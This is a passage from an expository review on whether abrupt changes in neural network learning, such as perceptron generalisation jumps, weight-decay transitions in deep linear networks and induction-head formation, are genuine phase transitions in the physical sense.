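An argument that Kadanoff proposed in the 1960s explains where the power laws come from. Divide a lattice of spins into blocks that are ℓ spins wide, and replace each block by a single spin that points the way most of its members do. Near the critical point, the new system should behave like the old one at a different distance from the critical temperature, so that t becomes ℓ^y·t for some number y. Measured in blocks, the correlation length is ℓ times shorter. Therefore

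ξ(t) = ℓ·ξ(ℓ^y·t).

For positive t, choosing ℓ so that ℓ^y·t = 1 gives ξ(t) = t^(−1/y)·ξ(1), which is a power law with ν = 1/y. In the two-dimensional Ising model, ν is 1, so y is also 1, and grouping spins into blocks three wide triples the distance from the critical temperature. At t = 0, repeating this step leaves the distance at zero, and the system looks statistically the same at every scale.

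Most microscopic details, such as the exact shape of the lattice, matter less after each step. Two materials that differ only in such details end up with the same large-scale description and therefore the same exponents. This argument does not give the value of y. Kenneth Wilson's renormalisation group, published in 1971, turned the argument into a method for calculating y.

### Critical slowing down

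A system near its critical point also takes longer to recover from a disturbance. Landau's free energy f(m) = (r/2)m² + m⁴/4 shows why. For positive r, its minimum at m = 0 has curvature r, so the minimum flattens as r approaches zero. Suppose that m moves downhill at a rate equal to the slope:

dm/dτ = −rm − m³,

where τ is time. A small disturbance then shrinks as e^(−rτ). Its lifetime is 1/r, which is 100 units at r = 0.01 and 10,000 at r = 0.0001. A weak field h shifts the minimum to m = h/r, so the susceptibility is also 1/r. The flatter the minimum, the further a given push moves the system and the more slowly it returns.

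At r = 0 only the cubic term remains, so recovery follows a power law in time instead of an exponential. The order parameter takes 4,950 time units to fall from 0.1 to 0.01, then another 495,000 to reach 0.001.

Anisimov notes that temperature disturbances in real fluids can last for hours or even days near the critical point. An experimenter who does not wait long enough measures a system that is still settling. Recovery from small disturbances can also slow near a discontinuous transition. In Landau's example, this happens because the metastable minimum at m = 0 flattens before it disappears.

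### From liquid to gas without a transition

Because the boiling line ends, a fluid can go around it. Take liquid ethane at 20 °C and 45 bar. If the pressure falls to 20 bar at the same temperature, the ethane boils at about 38 bar and its density jumps. There is another route to the same final state:

1. Raise the pressure to 60 bar, which is above the critical pressure.
2. Heat the ethane to 50 °C, which is above the critical temperature.
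3. Lower the pressure to 20 bar.
4. Cool the ethane back to 20 °C.

The fluid is now a gas, but it has not boiled. Its density changed continuously throughout, and no surface separated a liquid from a vapour. Kadanoff points out the same possibility on the phase diagram of water.

A change of this kind is a smooth crossover, which may be steep but stays rounded however large the system becomes. A magnet cooling in a weak field behaves the same way. Adding a field h = 0.001 to the Landau example gives rm + m³ = 0.001. As r falls from 0.1 through 0 to −0.1, m rises from 0.01 through 0.1 to 0.32. The susceptibility peaks at about 42, near r = 0.012, and then falls. These values describe an infinitely large magnet, so making the magnet bigger cannot turn the peak into a singularity. A steep rise in the order parameter can therefore occur without a phase transition, even when the fluctuations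 also peak.

The detour also limits what one can infer from comparing a system before and after a change. Kadanoff argues that if a material behaves in qualitatively different ways under two sets of conditions, there must be a phase transition somewhere in between. This argument works for a magnet without a field, because its magnetisation is exactly zero on one side of the transition and nonzero on the other. Liquid and gas differ only in degree, so whether a transition separates them depends on the route. Likewise, a network that scores 5 per cent on a test at one size and 90 per cent at another may have passed through either a transition or a crossover.

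### What it would mean for a network to be critical

Calling a neural network critical in the physical sense implies several testable claims. One is that its order parameter and susceptibility follow power laws in the distance from a particular value of the control parameter, over a wide enough range to rule out other curves. Another is that its fluctuations grow with system size, as they do in the Curie–Weiss magnet at T = 1. That magnet has no distances between its spins, and so no ordinary correlation length, but its susceptibility still diverges. A network without a natural notion of distance could therefore pass the same test, for instance if the variation in its order parameter between runs with different seeds grew with network size.

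The third claim is that different networks share the same exponents. Two architectures in one universality class might reach their critical points at different amounts of training data, but the power laws around those points should have the same exponents. A single exponent of 1/2 would be weak evidence, because the one-variable equation for m in the discussion of slowing down also produces it. A match between several exponents, including the relations among them, would be stronger evidence.

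If all networks train for the same number of steps, critical slowing down is likely to leave those nearest the critical point furthest from equilibrium. A measured curve could then look rounder than the equilibrium curve, or be steepest in the wrong place.

A threshold does not by itself imply any of this. Water at ordinary pressure boils at a sharp threshold of 100 °C, but its density jumps there and its correlation length stays close to the size of a few molecules. Water's critical point is at 374 °C and 221 bar.

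## Which networks have a transition whose order can be derived?

The order of a transition can be derived for some simple networks, although it can't be determined from a threshold alone. The first examples date from around 1990, when physicists used statistical mechanics to calculate how a network's errors fall as it is trained on more examples. Researchers later varied the weight decay instead, and found that whether the transition is continuous or discontinuous depends on the number of layers.

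### The jump to perfect generalisation

In 1990, Géza Györgyi calculated that a perceptron whose weights can only be +1 or −1 jumps from poor to perfect generalisation once it has enough training examples. *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks* (Lucibello and Malatesta, 2025) gives a modern derivation. A "teacher" perceptron multiplies each of an input's N random numbers by the corresponding weight, and the sign of the sum is the input's label, +1 or −1. A "student" perceptron of the same kind receives P labelled inputs, and its weights are drawn at random from all the settings that reproduce every label.

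The order parameter is the overlap between student and teacher,

r = (1/N) Σ wᵢtᵢ,

where wᵢ and tᵢ are the weights of the student and the teacher. The overlap is 1 if all the weights match and close to 0 if the student guesses at random. The student mislabels a new input with probability

ε = arccos(r)/π,

which is 50 per cent at r = 0, 25 per cent at r = 0.7 and zero at r = 1. The control parameter is α = P/N, the number of examples per weight. N and P both go to infinity while α stays fixed, so N plays the part that the number of spins plays in a magnet.

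As α increases from zero, the overlap at first rises gradually. At α ≈ 1.245 it jumps to 1, and the error drops from about a quarter to zero. The jump could not come before α = 1, because each label carries at most one bit of information and the teacher's weights contain N bits.

The poorly generalising state remains metastable up to its spinodal at α ≈ 1.492. *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990) describes the metastable state as a spin glass, in which the system is frozen in one of many disordered arrangements. A student that searches step by step can therefore get stuck even when the examples contain enough information to identify the teacher.

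### Why the student cannot approach the teacher gradually

A count of the possible students shows where the jump comes from. Let p = (1 + r)/2 be the share of weights that match the teacher's. The number of students with overlap r is roughly e^(N·s(r)), where

s(r) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Each example fails to expose such a student with probability 1 − ε. The expected number that survive all P examples is therefore about

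e^(N[s(r) + α ln(1 − ε)]).

With N = 1,000 and α = 1, about 10⁵⁷ students at r = 0.7, where 150 weights are wrong, fit all the examples. At r = 0.98, where only ten are wrong, the expected number is 0.00005. Few students are this close to the teacher to begin with, and the examples eliminate them efficiently, since a student with 1 per cent of its weights wrong still mislabels 6 per cent of inputs. A huge number of students therefore remain far from the teacher, with almost none in between. More examples eliminate these distant students until only the teacher is left.

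In this averaged count, the crowd of survivors disappears at α ≈ 1.448, a threshold proved in Lyuu and Rivin's *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*. *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (Baum and Lyuu, 1991) had earlier proved perfect generalisation at α = 2.0821. The transition for a typical set of examples comes sooner, at 1.245, because a few unusual sets leave enormous numbers of survivors and inflate the average. Physicists avoid this problem by averaging the logarithm of the number of survivors. They use the replica method, which calculates the average for several copies of the system and then extrapolates to zero copies.

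With continuous weights, a student can approach the teacher in arbitrarily small steps. *The Copycat Perceptron* (2023) notes that the perceptron with continuous weights does not have the first-order transition. *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines* (Schwarze and Hertz, 1993) studied networks in which many hidden units vote on the answer. But in these networks, the error dropped discontinuously with continuous weights as well as binary ones when the number of examples was proportional to the number of weights.

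### Gradual and sudden learning curves

Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, placed such results in a wider theory that allows the student to make mistakes on its training examples. The student's weights follow a Boltzmann distribution with the total training error as the energy, so the temperature controls how many mistakes the student makes. As before, the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of weights.

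If a network's weights and output vary smoothly, its error eventually falls as an inverse power of the number of examples, so each doubling of the data then reduces the error by a similar factor. Networks without this smoothness can have other learning curves, including a sudden transition from poor to perfect generalisation.

The student can generalise perfectly only if it can represent the teacher's rule exactly. Seung and colleagues also studied rules that the student cannot represent, which is more realistic for most practical networks. For these rules, their simpler approximations generally failed to predict the learning curves, and raising the temperature did not always make generalisation worse. Some of these problems had spin-glass phases, with many nearly equivalent solutions separated by high barriers. The perceptron's sharp transition is therefore a poor basis for predicting how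 an arbitrary network will behave.

### From training data to weight decay

Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, varied the strength of weight decay instead of the amount of data. They studied deep linear networks, which omit the nonlinear function in each unit. Such a network can compute only what a single linear layer could, because multiplying its weight matrices gives one matrix. Training is still a nonlinear problem because the output depends on products of weights from different layers.

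They proved that the order of the transition depends on depth:

- Without a hidden layer, the network has no transition.
- With one hidden layer, it has a second-order transition.
- With two or more hidden layers, it has a first-order transition.

The transition occurs when weight decay becomes so strong that the best network no longer learns anything from the data and instead has all its weights at zero, so its output doesn't depend on its input. Ziyin and Ueda used Ehrenfest's definition of order, with the lowest achievable loss in place of the free energy. A first-order transition is therefore a kink in the lowest loss as weight decay varies.

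### Deriving the order for one feature

The calculation is short for a single feature, meaning one pattern in the input that helps to predict one pattern in the output. Let η be the strength of the feature in the data and λ the strength that the network has learned. With L layers of weights, the simplest network is a chain of L numbers w₁, …, w_L whose product is λ. Its loss is

½(λ − η)² + (β/2)(w₁² + … + w_L²),

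where β is the strength of weight decay. For a given product λ, the sum of squares is smallest when all the weights have the same size, λ^(1/L). The sum is then Lλ^(2/L), which leaves a function of one variable:

f(λ) = ½(λ − η)² + (βL/2)λ^(2/L).

The values of β below depend on this convention, which differs between papers. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) omits the factor ½ from both the error and the penalty, which doubles the loss but leaves β unchanged. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) prints the penalty without the factor L, although its later equations include it. The penalty as printed would make every threshold L times larger.

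In a network with one layer (L = 1), the minimum is at λ = η/(1 + β), so stronger weight decay shrinks the learned feature smoothly but never removes it.

For a network with two layers (L = 2), the penalty is βλ, so the minimum is at λ = η − β when β < η and at λ = 0 when β ≥ η. The lowest loss is ½η² − ½(η − β)² before the transition at β = η and ½η² after it. Its first derivative with respect to β, η − β, falls continuously to zero at the transition, but its second derivative jumps from −1 to 0. The transition is therefore second-order in Ehrenfest's original sense.

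Written in terms of the weight w = √λ, the same loss is

½η² + (β − η)w² + ½w⁴,

which is Landau's formula for a continuous transition. The weight grows as √(η − β) and so has the mean-field exponent 1/2, while λ grows in proportion to η − β and has exponent 1. An exponent measured in a network therefore means little until the order parameter has been specified.

**Three or more layers.** For L above 2, setting the slope of f to zero gives

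βλ^(2/L) = λ(η − λ).

At the transition, this solution must also have the same loss as λ = 0, which is ½η². Substituting the first condition into the second gives λ − 2η + L(η − λ) = 0, and so

λ = η(L − 2)/(L − 1).

With three layers and η = 0.8, λ jumps between 0.4 and zero at β ≈ 0.295. Above this value, the learned state becomes metastable. Its λ shrinks to 0.2 as β increases, and the state disappears at β ≈ 0.351. The table gives the results for η = 0.8 at several depths.

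| Layers of weights (L) | Order of the transition | β at the transition | Jump in λ | β at which the learned state disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No transition | None | None | Never |
| 2 | Second | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | First | 0.295 | 0.40 | 0.351 |
| 4 | First | 0.195 | 0.53 | 0.275 |
| 10 | First | 0.068 | 0.71 | 0.194 |

The change at L = 3 comes from how the loss behaves when the weights are near zero. If all the weights equal a small number w, learning the feature lowers the loss by about ηw^L, while the penalty raises it by (βL/2)w². With two layers, both terms are proportional to w², so the term with the larger coefficient is larger. With three or more layers, the penalty is always larger close to zero, and the reduction from learning can exceed it only at larger w. A barrier therefore separates the two states.

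As L grows, the transition moves towards β = 0 and the size of the jump approaches the full strength η. Ziyin and Ueda proved that in the limit of infinite depth, the lowest loss itself jumps at β = 0. They call this a zeroth-order transition and note that it has no counterpart in physics.

### Trapping on either side of the jump

Unlike the zero state in the Landau example with a jump, the state λ = 0 remains a local minimum for every β above zero. A deep linear network that starts close enough to zero and trains without noise therefore stays there, however weak the weight decay.

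With three layers and η = 0.8, the barrier's height is about 0.022 at the transition, but only 0.0008 at β = 0.1. Mini-batch noise can carry a network over a barrier this low, and Ersoy and Wiesner propose this as an explanation of grokking.

Ziyin and Ueda's experiments agree with this account. They trained networks with two hidden layers, starting one group from larger weights and another from smaller weights. Across a wide range of weight decay, one of the two groups got stuck in a suboptimal state. The noise needed to escape that state corresponds more closely to the barrier in nucleation than to latent heat, which they describe as its counterpart.

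Ersoy and Wiesner changed β in small steps in a three-layer linear network with two features of strengths 0.8 and 0.9. The error jumped at β = 0.36 and 0.42. The formula predicts that the learned states disappear at 0.351 and 0.411, whereas the losses are already equal at 0.295 and 0.345. The network therefore kept each feature well past its equilibrium transition. The paper describes the direction of the sweep inconsistently, but jumps at these values fit a rising β, because if β were falling, a network at zero would be expected to stay there at least until the losses were equal.

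Two-layer networks have no barrier but do show critical slowing down. Ladewig and colleagues show that at β = η, the weight eventually shrinks only as 1/√t, where t is the training time. This is the same power law as in the Landau example.

### How far the result extends

Ziyin and Ueda's proof covers linear networks with a single output and allows random noise in the hidden units. For networks with two or more hidden layers, it shows that a first-order transition exists but does not give its location. Ladewig and colleagues derive the location for networks with several outputs by assuming no noise, unlimited data and a simple alignment between the patterns in the inputs and those that predict the outputs.

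Nonlinear networks may behave in the same way if they are nearly linear close to zero. The tanh function, for example, is almost a straight line for small inputs. Ziyin and Ueda trained tanh networks and found a second-order transition with one hidden layer and a first-order one with two. They trained the deeper network from starting weights at three different scales and took the lowest loss as an estimate of the true minimum. They warn that the theory may not apply to networks with the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, because its slope changes abruptly at zero.

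The transition depends on the form of the penalty as well as on the network, so depth alone does not determine it. If the penalty rises as a higher power of the weights than the learning term does, the learning term outweighs the penalty near zero and the inactive phase disappears. Ziyin and Ueda tested such a penalty and found no inactive phase, even when the penalty was very strong. Zero was still a saddle point, where the loss is flat but not at a minimum, and training took a long time to leave it.

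### Is it a phase transition if no size goes to infinity?

The chain of three weights has a true kink in its lowest loss, although it has only three parts. The earlier argument that a finite system has no singularity applies at temperatures above zero, where the free energy averages smoothly over all states. Ziyin and Ueda let the temperature go to zero, which leaves only the state with the lowest loss. The lowest of several smooth curves can have a kink where two of them cross.

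If the losses of two states differ by 0.001, the state with the lower loss has a probability of about 52 per cent at T = 0.01 and 99.995 per cent at T = 0.0001. The change from one state to the other sharpens as T falls, just as a magnet's reversal sharpens as N grows, so the quantity that goes to infinity here is 1/T. In the Bayesian account of Chen and colleagues, the number of training examples can take the place of 1/T, provided that the penalty grows in proportion to the data.

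There is a good case for calling this a phase transition. It satisfies Ehrenfest's definition exactly, and Ladewig and colleagues call it a zero-temperature transition. The result does not require an infinitely large network, which Ziyin and Ueda consider an advantage because it then applies directly to networks of practical size.

But the comparison with phase transitions is weaker because all the weights in the one-feature network reduce to a single number. A marble in a dish with two hollows also has a lowest position that switches when someone tilts the dish, but it has no collective behaviour, and few people would say that it has two phases. The calculation for the network doesn't require fluctuations that grow with network size or exponents shared by different architectures. Finite-size scaling can't be tested either, because there is no size to vary.

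"Zero-temperature transition" is therefore an accurate name for what happens to the lowest loss, as long as readers don't take it to imply the other properties of a critical point. Ordinary training also has noise, which acts roughly like a temperature above zero. A finite network that could explore all its states under this noise would show a rounded change. A network that stays trapped in some of its states can still jump, but the jump marks the end of a metastable state, not the equilibrium transition.

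### Features that disappear one at a time

Real data contain many features, and each can have its own transition. Ladewig and colleagues show that under their assumptions the loss splits into a separate one-variable problem for every feature. For features of strength 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3, a two-layer network has continuous transitions at exactly those values of β, while a three-layer network has discontinuous transitions at about 0.371, 0.179 and 0.080. As weight decay weakens, the best network picks up the strongest feature first.

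Ersoy, Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, looked for a similar sequence in a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits and has two hidden layers of 128 units each. They trained it without weight decay, then raised β in small steps and retrained it at every step. The error rose in five pronounced jumps, and at each jump the network could no longer recognise one or more particular digits.

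Three networks with different starting solutions produced indistinguishable curves, with jumps at the same distances from zero in weight space. Raising the learning rate tenfold left the transitions in place. These results make it unlikely that the jumps were accidents of a single run.

The shape of the error as a function of the weights explains the jump. Between two good solutions, this function can have a section that curves downwards, like the top of a hill. Weight decay tilts the landscape towards zero until the solution nearer to zero has the lower loss. Ersoy and colleagues measured the curvature near the fourth transition and found directions in which the curvature became negative just before the jump, as this account predicts.

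They conclude that the transitions are "not merely metaphorical". The evidence supports this for abrupt changes in the solutions that training finds. It is weaker for the equilibrium transition, because the procedure raises β from zero and can carry a network past the point of equal loss, as in the linear case. They also note that smaller transitions appear on closer inspection, so the count of five depends on which transitions are considered pronounced. All the numerical results come from feed-forward networks, where information passes straight from one layer to the next. They leave open whether language models have a similar hierarchy.

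### A data threshold for learning a feature

Recent theory also uses the amount of data as the control parameter again. In a 2024 talk, *Phase transition in high-dimensional learning*, Zdeborová reported that a toy model of attention has a phase transition between learning from the meaning of tokens and learning from their positions. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) derived a threshold for two-layer networks in which only the first layer learns.

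In this problem, each input is a list of d random numbers, but the correct output depends on only a few hidden directions in that d-dimensional space. Learning the feature means finding those directions. The number of examples n and the input dimension d both go to infinity with the ratio δ = n/d fixed. The number of hidden directions stays the same, and the network's width does not grow with n and d. The theory therefore has an infinite-size limit, but mainly the size of the data grows in it.

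Some directions are easy to find because the output is correlated with the input along them. Others are hard. If the output is the square of the input along one direction, for example, positive and negative inputs give the same answer and the correlation is zero. Gradient descent then proceeds in two stages:

1. Within a fixed number of steps, the network picks up the easy directions but remains almost perpendicular to the hard ones.
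2. Further progress depends on the curvature of the loss at the point it has reached. With enough data, the loss curves downwards along a direction that is partly aligned with the hidden one, and the network can follow it. With too little data, no such direction exists.

For the squared example with a single neuron, the predicted threshold is δ ≈ 6.0 examples per input dimension, while the best known efficient algorithm needs only δ = 1/2. With 4,000 input dimensions, these correspond to about 24,000 and 2,000 examples. Montanari and Wang ran 60 trials at each setting, with 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions, and the success rates matched the prediction well. A carefully chosen starting point reduced the observed threshold about fivefold.

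The threshold also depends on the learning rate, the loss and the nonlinear function. It is a property of a particular training procedure, whereas the jump in Györgyi's perceptron concerns all the students that fit the data. Training takes longer as δ approaches the threshold from above, because the downward curvature weakens, but this slowing does not establish whether the transition is continuous or discontinuous.

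Montanari and Wang prove the change in curvature for any fixed number of training steps. They hypothesize that this change is linked to what the network learns later, over times that grow with the logarithm of d, and their simulations support this. Deriving the transition's order would also require showing whether the final overlap with the hidden direction grows from zero at the threshold or jumps to a nonzero value there.

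## Are the sudden changes seen during training phase transitions?

The transitions derived for solvable networks appear when researchers compare networks trained under different conditions, but much of the interest in phase transitions comes from sudden changes within a single training run. The best-known example is the appearance of "induction heads" in language models, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) called a "phase change". Later work suggests the simpler explanation that training moves slowly through a nearly flat part of the loss and then speeds up, which requires no transition in the equilibrium.

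### Induction heads

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has many attention heads, each with its own pattern of attention to earlier tokens. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again, the head finds what followed "Marie" the first time and raises the probability of "Curie". It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which adds information about each token to the representation of the next, so that the representation of "Curie" includes the fact that "Marie" came before it. When "Marie" appears again, the induction head uses this information to attend to "Curie" and copy it as the prediction.

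Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through one training run each. They measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text without changing the weights. Their score was the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th, in nats (units based on natural logarithms). The score was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training and about 0.4 after 5 billion. At 0.4, a model typically gives the correct 500th token 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th, up from less than 1.2 times. During the same period, induction heads formed and the loss curve had a small bump.

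The timing alone does not show that induction heads cause the improvement. One check is to look at one-layer models, which never formed induction heads because they cannot combine heads from different layers. Their in-context learning barely improved. Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that each head could mix a token's "key", the information by which other tokens find it, with the key of the preceding token. With this "smeared key", one layer is enough for an induction head. After the change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than they had without it.

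In small models with only attention layers, removing the induction heads after training eliminated almost all in-context learning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that this shows only that the finished model needs these heads. The smeared-key experiment is better evidence about how the ability arises. Olsson and colleagues had no removal experiments for their largest models, where the evidence is mainly correlational.

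### Does the change sharpen in larger models?

Olsson and colleagues described the change as "perhaps analogous to e.g. ice melting", but their argument about induction heads does not depend on this comparison. The change was about the same size in every model with more than one layer, up to 13 billion parameters. Whether it was a phase transition depends on whether it also took place over a narrower range of training in larger models.

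Their measurements cannot settle this. They saved 200 snapshots of each small model, one about every 50 million tokens. For the main series, from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, they had only 14 or 15 snapshots per model, at step numbers that doubled each time. Where the number of tokens per step stayed constant, successive snapshots fell at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one lies between 2.5 and 5 billion. A change that took 2 billion tokens could look the same as one that took 0.2 billion. With one run per model, they also cannot tell how much the timing varies by chance.

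Even a narrower window would be ambiguous, since larger models may just learn faster. The timing also depends on more than size. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examined three models with around a billion parameters and found at least three strong induction heads by about 6 billion tokens in one, 20 billion in another and 23 billion in the third. These figures are upper limits, because the heads may have formed between the available snapshots.

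### Slow learning near a saddle

A deep linear network follows the same kind of equation as the earlier example of a sudden rise without a phase transition, in which x grew at the rate x(1 − x). Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the equations of gradient descent for a network with two layers of weights and uncorrelated inputs. Let η again be the strength of a feature in the data, and let u be the strength the network has learned so far, which is the product of one weight from each layer. If the two weights start equal and there is no weight decay,

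τ·du/dt = 2u(η − u),

where τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. Growth is slow at first because it is proportional to u itself: each layer's weight can grow only as fast as the other layer's weight allows. The time to get from u₀ to u is

t = (τ/2η) ln[u(η − u₀) / (u₀(η − u))].

The table gives the results for three features when τ = 1,000 steps and every u starts at one millionth.

| Strength of the feature (η) | Step at which u reaches 10% of η | Step at which u reaches 90% of η |
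|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,100 | 4,200 |
| 1 | 5,800 | 8,000 |
| 0.5 | 10,900 | 15,300 |

The loss, half the sum of the squared errors, falls in three stages, from 2.63 to 0.63, then to 0.13 and finally to zero. The data and the training settings stay the same throughout, so the equilibrium does not change, and the best solution is u = η at every step. If u starts at 10⁻¹² instead, the feature of strength 1 takes 12,700 steps to reach 10 per cent, but its rise from 10 to 90 per cent still takes 2,200 steps. The change looks sharper on a graph of the whole run only because the plateau before it is longer.

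The initial plateau lies near u = 0, a saddle point where the loss is flat but curves downwards in some directions. Saxe and colleagues note that the only local minima in this kind of network are the best solutions, so it has no metastable states. A network near the saddle needs only a small displacement in the right direction, which then grows, whereas metastable supercooled water needs a rare fluctuation to carry it over a barrier.

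The two mechanisms should therefore produce different variation between seeds. The waiting time for a rare random escape over a barrier has a standard deviation about as large as its mean. Near the saddle in the example, starting ten times closer to zero delays the feature of strength 1 by only about 1,150 steps.

### From one saddle to the next

Saddles also occur in nonlinear networks. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) proves that any point where a narrow network would stop learning has counterparts in a wider network of the same design. For example, the wider network can have two copies of a neuron that together produce the original neuron's output. These counterparts are usually saddles. A wide network can therefore slow down near a solution that a narrower one could have found, then bring another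 neuron or attention head into use and move towards the next saddle. This saddle-to-saddle learning produces a series of plateaus and drops in the loss.

In a simplified form of attention, small differences between heads grow quickly. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the equation dv/dt = v², where v is the size of a head's weights. If two heads start at 0.010 and 0.009, the second is only at about 0.08 when the first reaches 1. With more heads, the gaps between starting values are smaller, so the theory predicts shorter plateaus. Simulations confirmed this. In linear networks, extra width had little effect. Neither result resembles what happens in a magnet, where the transition becomes sharper as the magnet gets larger.

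The theory holds only under some conditions. Networks with large random starting weights generally do not learn this way, and tanh networks probably do not in general. Zhang and colleagues analyse the course of training only for two-layer networks, although their simulations show similar behaviour in many deeper ones. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies deep networks that start with small weights, near a saddle at zero, but it mainly analyses the first escape rather than the whole sequence.

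### Bifurcations

A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of a system's fixed points, the states in which it can remain, as a control parameter varies. Weight decay of strength β produces one in the two-layer linear network. The equation becomes

τ·du/dt = 2u(η − β − u).

If β is greater than η, any small u shrinks to zero. If β is less than η, zero is unstable and u grows to η − β. The bifurcation is at β = η, where the best solution also has its continuous transition. Learning slows near this point. With η = 1 and β = 0.9, u takes about 46,600 steps to reach a tenth of its final value, compared with 5,800 without weight decay.

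The S-shaped curve appears at every β below η, however far the network is from the bifurcation, so a sudden rise during a run isn't evidence that the network has crossed it. The network moves from an unstable fixed point to a stable one, but the fixed points don't change.

A bifurcation need not be an equilibrium phase transition either. Landau's example with a jump has one bifurcation where the outer minima appear and another where the minimum at m = 0 disappears. The equilibrium transition between them is not a bifurcation, because only the relative heights of the minima change there. Gradient descent without noise depends only on the slope at the network's current parameters, so it is unaffected when a distant minimum becomes the lowest.

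Movement can also be slow just after a bifurcation. When two fixed points meet and vanish, they leave a slow region called a ghost. *A ghost mechanism* (2025) uses this idea to explain abrupt learning in recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves. In a simplified model with one adjustable parameter, training started where the loss was nearly flat, and the loss fell abruptly after about 1,500 passes through the data.

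### What happens during a transformer's plateau?

Recent studies have looked for similar mechanisms in transformers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies a minimal two-layer transformer that receives a list of labelled items and must output the label of one of them. Assuming that all weights start at zero, that each training step uses the entire data distribution, and that some symmetry conditions hold, the paper proves that training changes only 19 combinations of the weights, however large the network is.

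In the experiments, three of these combinations made up the induction head. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the question attend to the correct label, and the last copies that label to the output. Training only these three gave almost the same loss curve, with a slightly earlier drop.

The copying part develops first because an average of everything in the list contains the correct label, so it is a better answer than zero. This part develops in a time proportional to N, the number of pairs in the list. The other two parts take a time proportional to N², so they take about four times as long when the list is twice as long. Once the network can copy and find the label, the remaining part grows quickly and the loss drops.

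This is strong evidence that an induction head can form abruptly without a phase transition. Training on the whole distribution has no mini-batch noise to carry the network over a barrier, and only three variables matter. The starting point isn't a true saddle, because the loss already slopes gently there. However, Muşat and colleagues simplified the task and the architecture, so their result does not show that full-sized language models learn the same way.

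A network can also make gradual progress that barely shows in its loss. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers modulo 17, with new examples at every step. Between about steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, but the share of attention on the correct positions was already rising. Over the whole run, this share grew from near 0 to near 0.8, more gradually than the accuracy did.

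Gopalani and Hu then multiplied the attention on the correct positions by a constant from the start of training. A factor of ten shortened the plateau, while factors of 0.5 and 0.2 lengthened it. A network that began with the attention weights from a finished run learned the rest without a significant plateau, but starting with finished weights in the other layers did not help. These results make the attention pattern, which did not jump, a better candidate for an order parameter than the loss.

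*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports a similar contrast for induction heads in language models. The induction scores jumped, but the most influential training samples were spread evenly across training. Induction heads still developed when the experimenters hid 95 per cent of the samples in the period of the jump, so no small set of examples seems to trigger the jump.

Some abilities develop in several stages. *Beyond Induction Heads* describes transformers that have to infer a task from examples instead of copying an answer from the text. Their internal mechanism changed from one stage to the next. This fits saddle-to-saddle learning but does not test it, because other training dynamics can also produce stages.

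### Phases in singular learning theory

A sudden change during training could still reflect an underlying equilibrium transition. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory makes this idea precise. In an ordinary statistical model, the posterior narrows around a single parameter setting as data accumulate, and the complexity λ is half the number of parameters. A neural network is "singular" because many different settings can compute the same function, and its λ is often smaller. The theory treats a phase as a region of parameter space around a particular kind of solution. Each region again has a free energy of about nL + λ ln n + a constant, where n is the number of examples and L is the loss.

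Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.02 lower than a simple one and a λ 1.5 higher, and their free energies are equal at n = 600. The complex region then holds about 15 per cent of the probability at n = 500, half at 600 and 85 per cent at 700. The most probable region switches at n = 600, and *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) calls such a switch a first-order Bayesian phase transition. At finite n, however, the probabilities change smoothly.

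Chen and colleagues tested the theory on a network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. When the six pairs of weights are drawn as arrows in a plane, the main solutions form regular polygons. A pentagon represents five inputs and leaves out the sixth, while a hexagon represents all six and has a lower loss. The hexagon's λ is 8.5 and the pentagon's is 7, because the hexagon fixes three more parameters and each adds 0.5. The theory predicted a switch from pentagon to hexagon near n = 600, and in samples from the posterior it happened between 600 and 700.

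Chen and colleagues also ran ordinary training on 1,000 examples, enough for the posterior to favour the hexagon, but never saw a run switch from pentagon to hexagon. They suggest that the switch may be possible but unlikely at any given step. The plateaus in training did correspond to solutions that the theory identifies, and when the loss dropped, the estimated λ rose.

The two kinds of transition can therefore involve the same solutions without happening together. Chen and colleagues say the two are not necessarily related. For two of the sudden changes they observed in training, they could not determine whether the proposed Bayesian counterpart exists.

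*Math for AI safety* (2026) likewise notes that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to gradient descent with mini-batches, though it can still help describe training. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) estimated λ as transformers trained, and most of the stages it identified coincided with changes in the networks' structure and behaviour. But λ can change whenever a network moves from one solution to another, whatever the reason, so this does not show that the two solutions' free energies crossed. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) calls the theory's connection with ordinary training conjectural.

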